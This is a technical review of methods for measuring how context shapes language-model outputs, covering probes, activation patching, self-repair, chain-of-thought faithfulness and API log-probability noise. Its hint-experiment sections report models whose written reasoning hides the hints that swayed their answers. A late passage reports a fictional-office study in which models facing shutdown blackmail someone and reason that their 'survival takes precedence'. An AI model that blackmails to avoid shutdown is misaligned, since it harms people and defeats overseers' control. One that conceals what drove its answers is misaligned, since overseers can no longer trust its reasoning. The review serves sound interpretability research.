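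LongPPL works poorly when there are few key tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than ten because their scores were sometimes extremely high. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), a study of short reasoning texts, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 with model performance, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. These texts had little distant context to measure, so the result mainly shows that LongPPL is less useful on short texts.

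In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a transformer of a common type can confidently copy arbitrarily long versions of one sequence, there are other sequences that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. For example, a model may copy a long string of zeros correctly but fail when the last digit is a one. Because perplexity averages over all the tokens, that single error affects it less as the string gets longer. Veličković and colleagues accept that LongPPL may avoid this problem, because it averages over far fewer tokens.

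Their other objection, that perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy, also applies to LongPPL. Suppose a model chooses between two options and always gives its choice a probability of 0.7. If it is right 70% of the time, its average loss is 0.61 nats. Another model is right 80% of the time but always gives its choice 0.99, so its average loss is 0.93 nats. The second model is more accurate but has worse perplexity, because it gives the correct option a probability of only 0.01 whenever it is wrong. Selecting key tokens doesn't change this, so researchers should also report how often the model's top prediction for those tokens is correct.

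### Reading information with a probe

When the output doesn't change, researchers can look for the information inside the model. To train a probe for the place of a meeting, they would collect the vector $h$ at a chosen layer and position from many prompts, some placing the meeting in Paris and others in Lyon. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{Paris} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

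is high for the first group and low for the second. If the probe also works on new prompts, the vectors carry information that distinguishes the two groups. It may detect only the word "Paris", so the test prompts should include notices that mention both cities and reverse their roles.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) used a probe to find information that a model's answer may not reveal. They gave five chat models questions with words deleted, replaced or misspelled, or with irrelevant sentences inserted. They protected the answer from these edits, so each question still had the same correct answer. The models answered some of the damaged questions correctly and others incorrectly.

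A probe that read only the vector after the first block of layers could partly predict which prompts would fail. Its average area under the ROC curve was 0.78, meaning it rated a failing prompt as riskier than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught about 2.6 times as many failures as flagging 10% at random. The model's internal state therefore contained signs of the coming failure, but a wrong answer may look as confident as a right one.

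These results don't show that the model itself used the signs of failure. Garg and Beck trained the probe on known outcomes, and the model's later layers may never extract the information it found. Ahmad and colleagues also found a difference between what a model contains and what it uses. They selected neurons and similar components whose output weights were linked to words for "true" or "false". Some of these had no measurable effect on the model's verdict, and others made that verdict less likely.

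A failed probe is also inconclusive. The information may be at another position, or in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

### Changing the information with activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a vector affects the output. A researcher runs the model on a notice that says Paris and another that says Lyon. During the Lyon run, the researcher overwrites one vector with the corresponding vector from the Paris run and lets the model finish. If $r$ is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Lyon", the share of the difference that the patch restores is

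$$\frac{r_{\text{patched}} - r_{\text{Lyon}}}{r_{\text{Paris}} - r_{\text{Lyon}}}$$

For example, if $r$ is 4 in the Paris run, −4 in the Lyon run and 2 after the patch, the patch has restored 75% of the difference. The two notices need to produce different answers, or there is no difference to restore. This is another reason to compare a true fact with a false one instead of deleting the fact.

The result of patching depends on which layer and position the researcher patches. Garg and Beck trained a ten-layer model on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers in its input. They patched in vectors from the original sequence and measured the change in the correct answer's logit. In the first layer, patching the position of a replaced number had about 20 times the effect of patching an unchanged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the unchanged positions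 had more effect, and in late layers almost all the effect was at the final position. The pretrained chat models showed a similar pattern. A researcher who patched only the position of the original fact in a late layer could find no effect, because the information had already moved to other positions.

A successful patch shows that the vector can change the answer, but not which information in the vector was responsible, because patching replaces everything the vector represents. The notices should therefore differ only in the fact under test. A small effect is harder to interpret because other parts of the network may compensate for the change.

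### Self-repair

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, partly compensating for the loss. Other late layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, lowered it less after the replacement.

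This explains how a component can contribute a lot to an answer even though disabling it changes little. The direct effect is what a component itself adds to the answer's logit. The total effect of disabling it also includes the reactions of later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the component's direct effect:

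$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If disabling an attention head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and disabling a head sometimes improved the prediction.

Layer normalisation explains part of self-repair. In this step, a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size before computing the logits. Disabling a head often makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.2 of it, and disabling the head increases the scaling factor by 2%. The remaining 14.8 becomes about 15.1, so the logit rises even though the head was helping. Rushing and Nanda estimate that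 this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair. Setting a head's output to zero can distort the rescaling especially strongly, which is another reason to replace it with an output from another prompt.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that components start compensating after a disturbance. They argue that many components oppose the main signal all the time, and that weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. They describe a component's contribution to the correct verdict as a straight line:

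$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose applied to the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict. A negative $\gamma$ means that the component works as a counterweight. For example, if its own contribution is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −2, it lowers the correct verdict's margin by 1.5 in the intact model and raises it by 2.5 after a full swap.

In four chat models, 52 of 81 components counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. The fitted lines also predicted results at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit. This is good evidence that the components don't switch suddenly from inactive to active on this task, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because the task was a simple true-or-false judgement and the components were chosen for their links to words about truth. Rushing and Nanda, who tested ordinary text, thought a single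 mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

Under either explanation, disabling one component at a time can hide the importance of some components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified eight backup heads that take over when three primary heads are disabled. Ranking heads by the effect of disabling each one alone barely separated the backups from other heads, with an area under the curve of 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the primary heads were disabled raised the area to 0.94.

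## What happens when the model reasons in writing before it answers?

The measures described so far score an answer that comes straight after the prompt. Many current models first write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then predict their answer from both the prompt and the chain. Information in the prompt can therefore change the answer by changing the reasoning. Once the chain ends with "so the answer must be B", the model will give B a high probability even if a researcher deletes the information in the prompt that led to that conclusion.

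### Total and direct effects

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with the hint "A professor thinks the answer is B". A researcher runs the model many times, and its reasoning ends in answer B 80% of the time with the hint and 20% of the time without it. The total effect of the hint is

$$\log 0.80 - \log 0.20 = 1.39 \text{ nats}$$

The researcher then adds the same finished chain, one that argues for B, after both prompts. B now has a probability of 0.99 with the hint and 0.98 without it, so the direct effect is only 0.01 nats. Anyone who measured only the direct effect would conclude that the hint hardly mattered, although it made B four times as likely.

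The two results differ because the probability of an answer $y$ is a sum over all the chains $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

Adding the hint to the prompt $x$ can change both which chains the model tends to write and how probable the answer is after a given chain. The direct effect covers only the second change.

The hint's direct effect also depends on the chain of reasoning. After a chain that argues for A, the hint might raise the probability of B from 0.005 to 0.015. That is a direct effect of 1.1 nats, but the model would still almost never answer B.

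Researchers can measure the effect that passes through the reasoning by combining each prompt with chains written under the other prompt. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies this approach, called causal mediation analysis, to reasoning chains. The table continues the invented example and gives the average probability of B.

| | Chains written without the hint | Chains written with the hint |
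|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.21 | 0.80 |

Adding the hint but keeping the original chains raises the probability by 0.01, which is the direct effect. Leaving the hint out but using the chains the model wrote with it raises the probability by 0.59, which is the indirect effect. The two effects add up to the total change of 0.60 here, but they don't have to, because the hint's direct effect may be different when the model uses the chains it wrote with the hint.

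### Estimating the total effect

Nobody can sum over every possible chain, so researchers estimate the total effect by sampling. They let the model write $N$ chains under each prompt and average the answer's probability:

$$\hat{P}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(y \mid x, r_i)$$

The estimated total effect is the logarithm of this average with the hint minus the logarithm of the average without it. Counting how often the model gives the answer also works but is noisier. The sampling error of both estimates shrinks as $N$ grows.

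The researcher has to combine the probabilities before taking the logarithm, as with alternative spellings of an answer. Averaging the log probabilities from each chain would give a total effect of about 3.4 nats in the example instead of 1.39, because the chains that make B very unlikely would dominate the average.

The total effect also depends on the sampling temperature, which now applies to every token of the reasoning. At temperature zero, the model writes a single chain of reasoning for each prompt, so the researcher learns only whether the answer changed.

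### What probabilities can and can't show

Sampled answers and token probabilities can show whether the information changed the answer. They can also show whether the reasoning text changed the answer, if the researcher edits, cuts or replaces the text and measures again. They can't show whether the text mentions the information, so a person or another model has to read the text and judge that. Nearly all of the information's effect on the answer can come through reasoning text that never mentions it, and the text can also discuss information that had no effect.

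### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depended on its reasoning text. A 175-billion-parameter chat model wrote 100 chains of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. They cut each chain short after each sentence in turn, asked for the answer immediately, and read the probabilities of the options. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the text probably didn't determine the answer.

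The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and two sets of school science questions. Without reasoning, the model already got 96% of the easier science questions right, compared with 28% of the algebra problems.

Rows of dots in place of the written reasoning didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning. Larger models generally depended less on their written reasoning, probably because they could answer more of these questions without it.

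Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, ran a similar test on two open models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped the reasoning at different points, asked for an answer, and applied softmax to the logits of the four option letters. A separate language model read the same partial reasoning and judged whether it had reached an answer.

On MMLU exam questions, the forced answers matched the model's final answer with high accuracy from the start, well before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates at which the forced answers and the reader's judgements improved was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond, where zero means equal rates. The two question sets differed much less for GPT-OSS, at 0.334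 and 0.185.

An answer that is predictable early may still change later. In one case, a probe on DeepSeek-R1's internal vectors indicated about 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right in Python 2. The model then took into account that the question was about Python 3 and changed its answer. A forced answer measures the answer the model would give if its reasoning stopped at that point, which the remaining text might have changed.

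The same test on a newer forecasting model suggests that reasoning often confirms an answer the model would have given anyway. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a 32-billion-parameter model answer questions about news events with an empty reasoning section. The immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected just 4% of the wrong immediate answers.

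For questions like these, comparing immediate answers with and without an article might give an estimate of the article's total effect with little compute. But on a third of the questions, the model's immediate answer differed from its answer after reasoning, so the researcher would need to check the estimate against full chains of reasoning.

### Changing a step and continuing

A researcher can also corrupt the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. In one example, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct reasoning multiplies these to get 7.2%. After the other model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The answer clearly depended on the text in this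 case. Across tasks, the results broadly agreed with those from cutting the reasoning short.

If a step in the model's written reasoning is corrupted and the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it in a later step. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents later correction by removing everything after the corrupted step. Because this also shortens the chain, the result needs to be compared with an uncorrupted chain cut at the same point.

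Forced answers can miss the importance of an early step that only pays off later. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence $S_i$, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, where the model could write a different sentence $T_i$. They then compared the distributions of final answers, using only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original:

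$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A \mid S_i)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence, and $A'$ is the final answer with a replacement. These probabilities are frequencies from complete runs rather than the model's token probabilities, so the method also works when answers take many tokens.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 needs. It first multiplied five digits by four bits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In the thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the effect, because it had not yet done the conversion.

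In 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt influenced the final answer more than calculations did. When influence was measured with forced answers, calculations appeared to matter most. The chains came from only ten mathematics problems, each of which the model solved 25 to 75% of the time, so these findings may not apply to other tasks.

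Inserted text can also understate the effect of reasoning if it doesn't fit what came before. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage models from blackmailing someone in a fictional office scenario by inserting sentences into their reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other chains had average effects close to zero. Sentences with the same kind of message, but generated by the model itself at that point, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A corruption test that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

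### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to find where a hint enters the reasoning. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model each exam question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions where the hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then put the first sentence of that chain after the prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

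As Macar and colleagues added sentences, the hinted answer usually became gradually more common, and no single sentence accounted for most of the rise. They call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often in chains written with the hint.

The total effect of the hint is well supported because it comes from 100 runs with the hint and 100 without it. The gradual rise is weaker evidence because the researchers had picked chains that ended in the hinted answer. If a chain written without the hint reached the same answer, moving it to another run would probably also make that answer more common. Comparing the hinted chains with such chains would show how much of the pattern is specific to the hint.

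Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured direct and indirect effects with the probability of the hinted answer's token. Their definitions match the table of invented values:

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\big]$$

where $x_h$ is the prompt with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ are the chains written without and with it. With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three small chat models on all three datasets, even though the researchers had selected chains that did not appear to mention the hint.

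The direct effect was generally larger when the prompt stated the answer in a metadata tag, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the right answer in the examples and the suggested one in the question. In Qwen3 32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely. Measuring only the total effect could miss this, because a positive direct effect could offset it.

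The experiment's main weakness is its selection of chains. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to detect mentions of the hint, but it found only 31% of the mentions they had labeled themselves. Some of the chains classified as leaving out the hint may therefore have mentioned it, so the experiment is better evidence that reasoning carries the hint's effect than that it does so without mentioning the hint.

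### Does the reasoning report what influenced it?

Hint experiments add a suggestion to a question and check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges it when the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the main earlier studies. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that biasing features in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, shifted models' answers although their explanations never mentioned them. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

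Young repeated this design with 12 open reasoning models, most of them newer, on 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. Across the five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, and a Claude model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size.

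These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. The Claude judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Another procedure counted any chain containing certain keywords as acknowledgement and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude judge (%) | Acknowledged, keywords and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
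| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A metadata tag contains the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

A chain that mentions the professor but then argues for B for other reasons would pass the keyword test, but the Claude judge might reject it. This may explain much of the difference for the professor's hint. With the Claude judge, DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen, Benton and colleagues. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

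Young's test for influence is also cruder than an estimate of the total effect, because it compares one run with the hint and one without, at a temperature of zero. It misses hints that make the hinted option more probable without making it the model's answer. Almost any addition to the prompt might also change the answer when two options are nearly equally probable, sometimes to the hinted option by chance. In those cases, the hint's content had no influence for the model to report in its reasoning. A placebo hint that mentions a professor but no answer would show how often this happens.

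Reasoning models usually write their reasoning in a separate section before giving the user a shorter answer, and they can acknowledge a hint in one part without mentioning it in the other. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both parts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. The hint was mentioned only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who saw only the answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention influential cues much more often than other models do.

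Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be an incomplete summary of the model's reasoning rather than a misrepresentation of it. When they sampled 16 chains from a small Gemma model given a professor's hint, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was close to 90%. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of the 16 would mention it 89% of the time. Someone who read a single chain would then usually see no mention of the hint.

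Hints are artificial, so Sarfati and colleagues also removed real news articles from the prompts of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. With and without each article, they averaged the probability stated in the model's answer over three runs. Of 460 removals that moved the forecast by more than 0.05, 107 (23%) changed the reasoning text no more than rerunning the same prompt did. With only three runs, some of these forecast shifts may have been due to chance. But the measure of text change was noisy too, so some reasoning that didn't use the article may have been counted as changed.

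The model disclosed its use of fabricated articles much more often. It adopted the misleading evidence and cited it in 81.2% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 23%, because one test checks for a citation and the other checks for any change in the text.

A model's written reasoning can also include a reason that had little effect on its decision. In the blackmail scenario, the model learns that the company is about to shut it down, and some chains include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues resampled until this idea no longer appeared in the chain. The distribution of the model's final actions barely changed, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues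 caution that resampling the text can't rule out that self-preservation plays a part inside the model without appearing in the text.

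## How much can be measured through a commercial interface, and how much of it is noise?

Many of the experiments described so far used open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own machines, reading every logit and scoring any text. Researchers can reach the most capable commercial models only through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a prompt and returns a response. Only some of these models return log probabilities along with the text. Repeating an identical request can also produce slightly different log probabilities, so a small shift may have nothing to do with the context.

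### What the providers return

OpenAI's chat API can return the log probability of each token the model generates, plus those of the most likely alternatives at the same position. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the limit in October 2026 was 20 tokens per position, and the API sometimes returns fewer than requested. It returns log probabilities only for the output, so a researcher can't use it to get the probability of an answer they supply.

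An older OpenAI endpoint came closer to allowing this. According to OpenAI's *Create completion* in August 2026, its "echo" option returned the prompt together with the completion, and the API gave at most five alternatives per position. Researchers could use the option to score supplied text on OpenAI's base models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the three models listed for this endpoint.

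Access to token probabilities in OpenAI's newer models depends on whether a user can switch off the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The table combines information from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* and *Using GPT-6*.

| Models | Can the user switch reasoning off? | Log probabilities | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No | None | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Yes, and this is the default | Only with reasoning off | September 2026 |
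| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only with reasoning off | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | November 2026 |

The strongest model in the table, GPT-6 Astra, therefore gives researchers no log probabilities. OpenAI also encrypts the reasoning tokens it returns. A program can pass them back to the model in a later turn, but researchers can't read or edit them, which rules out most of the experiments that cut or alter a chain of thought.

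Google added log probabilities to its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. They show which other words were likely but not what made them likely, so Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, claims too much by presenting them as a view into why a model chose one word over another. Like OpenAI, Google returns log probabilities only for output tokens. Users can set the number of alternatives. A user reported on Google's developer forum that a newer Google interface lacks the log probability settings (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*).

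Google also returns the average log probability of each response. If the model writes different responses with and without a document, the difference between their averages reflects the change in text as well as the change in prompt, so it is not a log-probability shift.

The documentation doesn't always match what the servers do. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from before May 2026, one user got five alternatives per position from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error for any number above one. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list when the user also required a fixed response format, which is an obvious way to make answers easier to compare. A user of the older Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote in *Get logprobs at output token level* that three requests were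 enough to reach a daily limit. A short trial with the exact model and settings will reveal such problems before a researcher designs a study around them.

### What each kind of access permits

| Access | Log-probability shift | KL divergence between next-token distributions | Attribution to single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logits, for any supplied text | For any response | Exact | For any response |
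| Generated tokens and the top 20 | For short answers on both lists | A lower bound | For short answers on every list |
| Text only | Estimated by sampling | Estimated for a few common answers | Possible, but with very many samples |

The main limitation of output-only access is that it doesn't allow teacher forcing. Leave-one-out attribution and ContextCite both need it to rescore the model's original response after deleting sentences from the prompt. Through a chat API, the model instead writes a new response to each shortened prompt, and the log probabilities are for that new text.

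The usual workaround is to ask a question with a one-token answer, such as an option letter. The answer has a good chance of being among the top 20 tokens at the first position even when the model generates something else. Longer answers are harder to measure. To find the probability of "Charles Darwin", the researcher needs the probability of "Darwin" after "Charles", which the API returns only if the model wrote "Charles".

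### The error from a truncated list

An answer missing from the list still has some probability. That probability can't be higher than that of the least likely token on the list, or than the total left over for unlisted tokens, so the smaller of these two numbers is an upper limit.

Consider again the false sentence that raised "Oz" from 0.0001 to 0.60 as the capital of Slovenia. Without the sentence, "Oz" would probably be missing from the top 20. If the twentieth token had a probability of 0.001, the researcher could conclude only that "Oz" was somewhere between 0 and 0.001, and therefore that

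$$\Delta(\text{Oz}) \geq \log \frac{0.60}{0.001} = 6.4 \text{ nats}$$

The true shift is 8.7. Treating 0.001 as the measured value would understate it, and using zero would make it infinite. If an answer is missing from both lists, the data don't show whether its probability rose or fell.

The KL divergence needs similar care. Some analysts rescale each list so that its probabilities add up to one, but two lists with different tokens then describe different sets of outcomes. It is safer to keep the tokens that are on both lists and combine everything else into a single category. Merging outcomes can only lower a KL divergence, so the result is a valid lower bound. In the example, with "Ljubljana" as the only shared token, the calculation is

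$$0.30 \log \frac{0.30}{0.90} + 0.70 \log \frac{0.70}{0.10} = 1.0 \text{ nats}$$

The true value is 4.9 nats, so this bound misses most of the change. Keeping "Oz" as a separate category and using its upper limit of 0.001 raises the bound to 3.5 nats.

Truncation hardly affects the plain change in probability. For "Oz", this change must be between 0.599 and 0.600, whatever the missing value was. Researchers with output-only access can therefore measure changes in the probability of likely answers well, but they often can't measure how improbable an answer was without the context.

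### Estimating probabilities by sampling

If an API returns only text, a researcher can send the same prompt many times and count how often each answer comes back. The share of responses with a given answer estimates its probability. For an answer with a true probability $p$ and $n$ independent samples, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

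Estimating probabilities by repeated sampling works well for common answers and badly for rare ones. Suppose a document raises an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, and the researcher draws 1,000 samples under each condition. The expected counts are 1 and 10. The difference in probability, 0.009, has a standard error of 0.0033, so it is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. That is enough to suggest an effect but not to measure its size well. There is also a 37% chance that the answer never appears in the 1,000 samples without the document, which would make the estimated log-probability shift infinite. With an open-weight model, one scored pass over each prompt would give both probabilities without sampling error.

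Estimating a probability of 0.5 to within about 10% of its value takes 100 samples, while estimating a probability of 0.001 with the same relative precision takes roughly 100,000. Attribution multiplies the number of samples needed, since testing 32 shortened versions of a prompt with 1,000 samples each would require 32,000 responses to explain one answer.

For one-token answers, a setting called logit bias can reduce this cost a great deal. OpenAI describes it as a number between −100 and 100 that the software adds to a chosen token's logit before sampling. Adding $b$ to the logit raises the log odds of that token by exactly $b$, so a researcher can make a rare answer common, count it, and subtract the bias afterwards:

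$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \log \frac{\hat{p}_b}{1-\hat{p}_b} - b$$

Here $\hat{p}_b$ is the share of samples with the answer when the bias is on. A bias of 7 raises probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 to about 0.52 and 0.92. With 1,000 samples each, the difference in log odds is nearly 18 standard errors from zero. The formula assumes a sampling temperature of 1 and no other changes to the distribution. OpenAI warns that the exact effect of the bias varies between models and that reasoning models may not support every setting, so it would be wise to test the method first on an answer whose probability is known.

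Samples can also come from a distribution that the provider has trimmed. In nucleus sampling, the software considers only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability called top-p. If top-p is 0.98 and the leading token has a probability of 0.985, no other token can appear. An answer whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 between two conditions would then be absent from every sample in both. One user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* claims that some of OpenAI's models previously accepted only a top-p of 0.98. OpenAI requires users to leave out temperature and top-p whenever reasoning is on, so researchers can measure GPT-6 Astra's answers only under OpenAI's own settings.

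For reasoning models, sampling has the advantage of capturing the total effect of the information. A log probability from the same model with its reasoning switched off would miss any effect the information has through the reasoning.

### Why identical requests give different numbers

A fixed model can produce different logits for the same prompt, although in principle they should be identical every time. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps four significant digits starts with 1,000 and adds 0.4 twice, it gets 1,000, because it rounds the small amount away each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

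A large language model adds up billions of products for every token, and the server splits this work among many processors. How it splits the work can depend on the batch, the group of requests it processes together. The batch depends on how many other customers are using the service, so the same prompt can produce different rounding errors at noon and at midnight.

The size of these errors depends on numerical precision. Many systems use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. A logit of 20.05 is rounded to 20 and one of 20.07 to 20.125, so a tiny difference earlier in the calculation can become a gap of 0.125 nats, which changes a token's odds by about 13%. In a 32-bit format, the steps in the same range are about 0.000002. Servers often mix formats, so these figures indicate only how large the noise could plausibly be, not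 how large it is for a given model.

Noise in the logits affects the log probabilities of unlikely answers most. If a token's logit changes by a small amount $\delta$ and the others stay the same, its log probability changes by about $(1-p)\,\delta$. With a $\delta$ of 0.1, the log probability changes by only 0.001 nats for an answer with probability 0.99, but by almost 0.1 nats for an answer with probability 0.001. A context that makes an answer likely also makes its measured log probability more stable, so the researcher needs to estimate the noise separately with and without the context.

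Rounding can change the text as well. At a temperature of zero, a small error changes the chosen token only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. But once one token differs, the model continues from different text and may reach another answer. This is more likely with long reasoning because there are many more tokens where a near tie can occur.

OpenAI's chat API has a "seed" setting that is meant to make sampling repeatable. The seed fixes the random draws, but rounding errors can still vary between runs and change the probabilities behind those draws. OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical results even with the same seed, and it now lists the setting as deprecated, meaning due for removal.

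A provider may also change the model or the software that runs it, for example by storing the weights at lower precision to save money. Such a change can persist, so averaging over repeated requests won't remove its effect. OpenAI's API can return a code called the system fingerprint, which helps users notice changes in the server configuration. Users can also request a dated version of a model instead of a general name that might later point to a different one. In October 2026, OpenAI listed dated versions for models up to GPT-5.5 but only undated names for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

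If a researcher runs all the prompts without the document on Monday and all those with it on Tuesday, a change to the system on Monday night will look like an effect of the document. Alternating between the two conditions spreads the effect of such a change across both. Providers also eventually retire models. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to shut down on 14 January 2027, after which nobody will be able to repeat a study of them through the standard API.

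### Measuring the noise floor

The most direct way to measure the noise is to send the same request repeatedly and see how much the token probabilities vary. That spread is the noise floor, and a shift must be clearly larger than it to count as evidence that the information influenced the model.

Suppose 20 identical requests give log probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, both with and without a document. The shift between one run of each has a standard deviation of

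$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.07 \text{ nats}$$

A single measured shift of 0.10 nats could then easily be noise, but a shift of 0.50 probably would not be. Averaging 20 runs under each condition reduces the standard deviation to about 0.016 nats, if the errors are independent. Requests sent within the same minute may share a server and a similar load, so a researcher should spread them over the hours or days that the real experiment will take.

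Clearing the noise floor shows only that the two prompts produced different outputs, so the study still needs placebo contexts.

### Many questions, and honest error bars

Repeating one prompt 10,000 times gives a very precise answer about that prompt only, so researchers need many questions and several phrasings of each.

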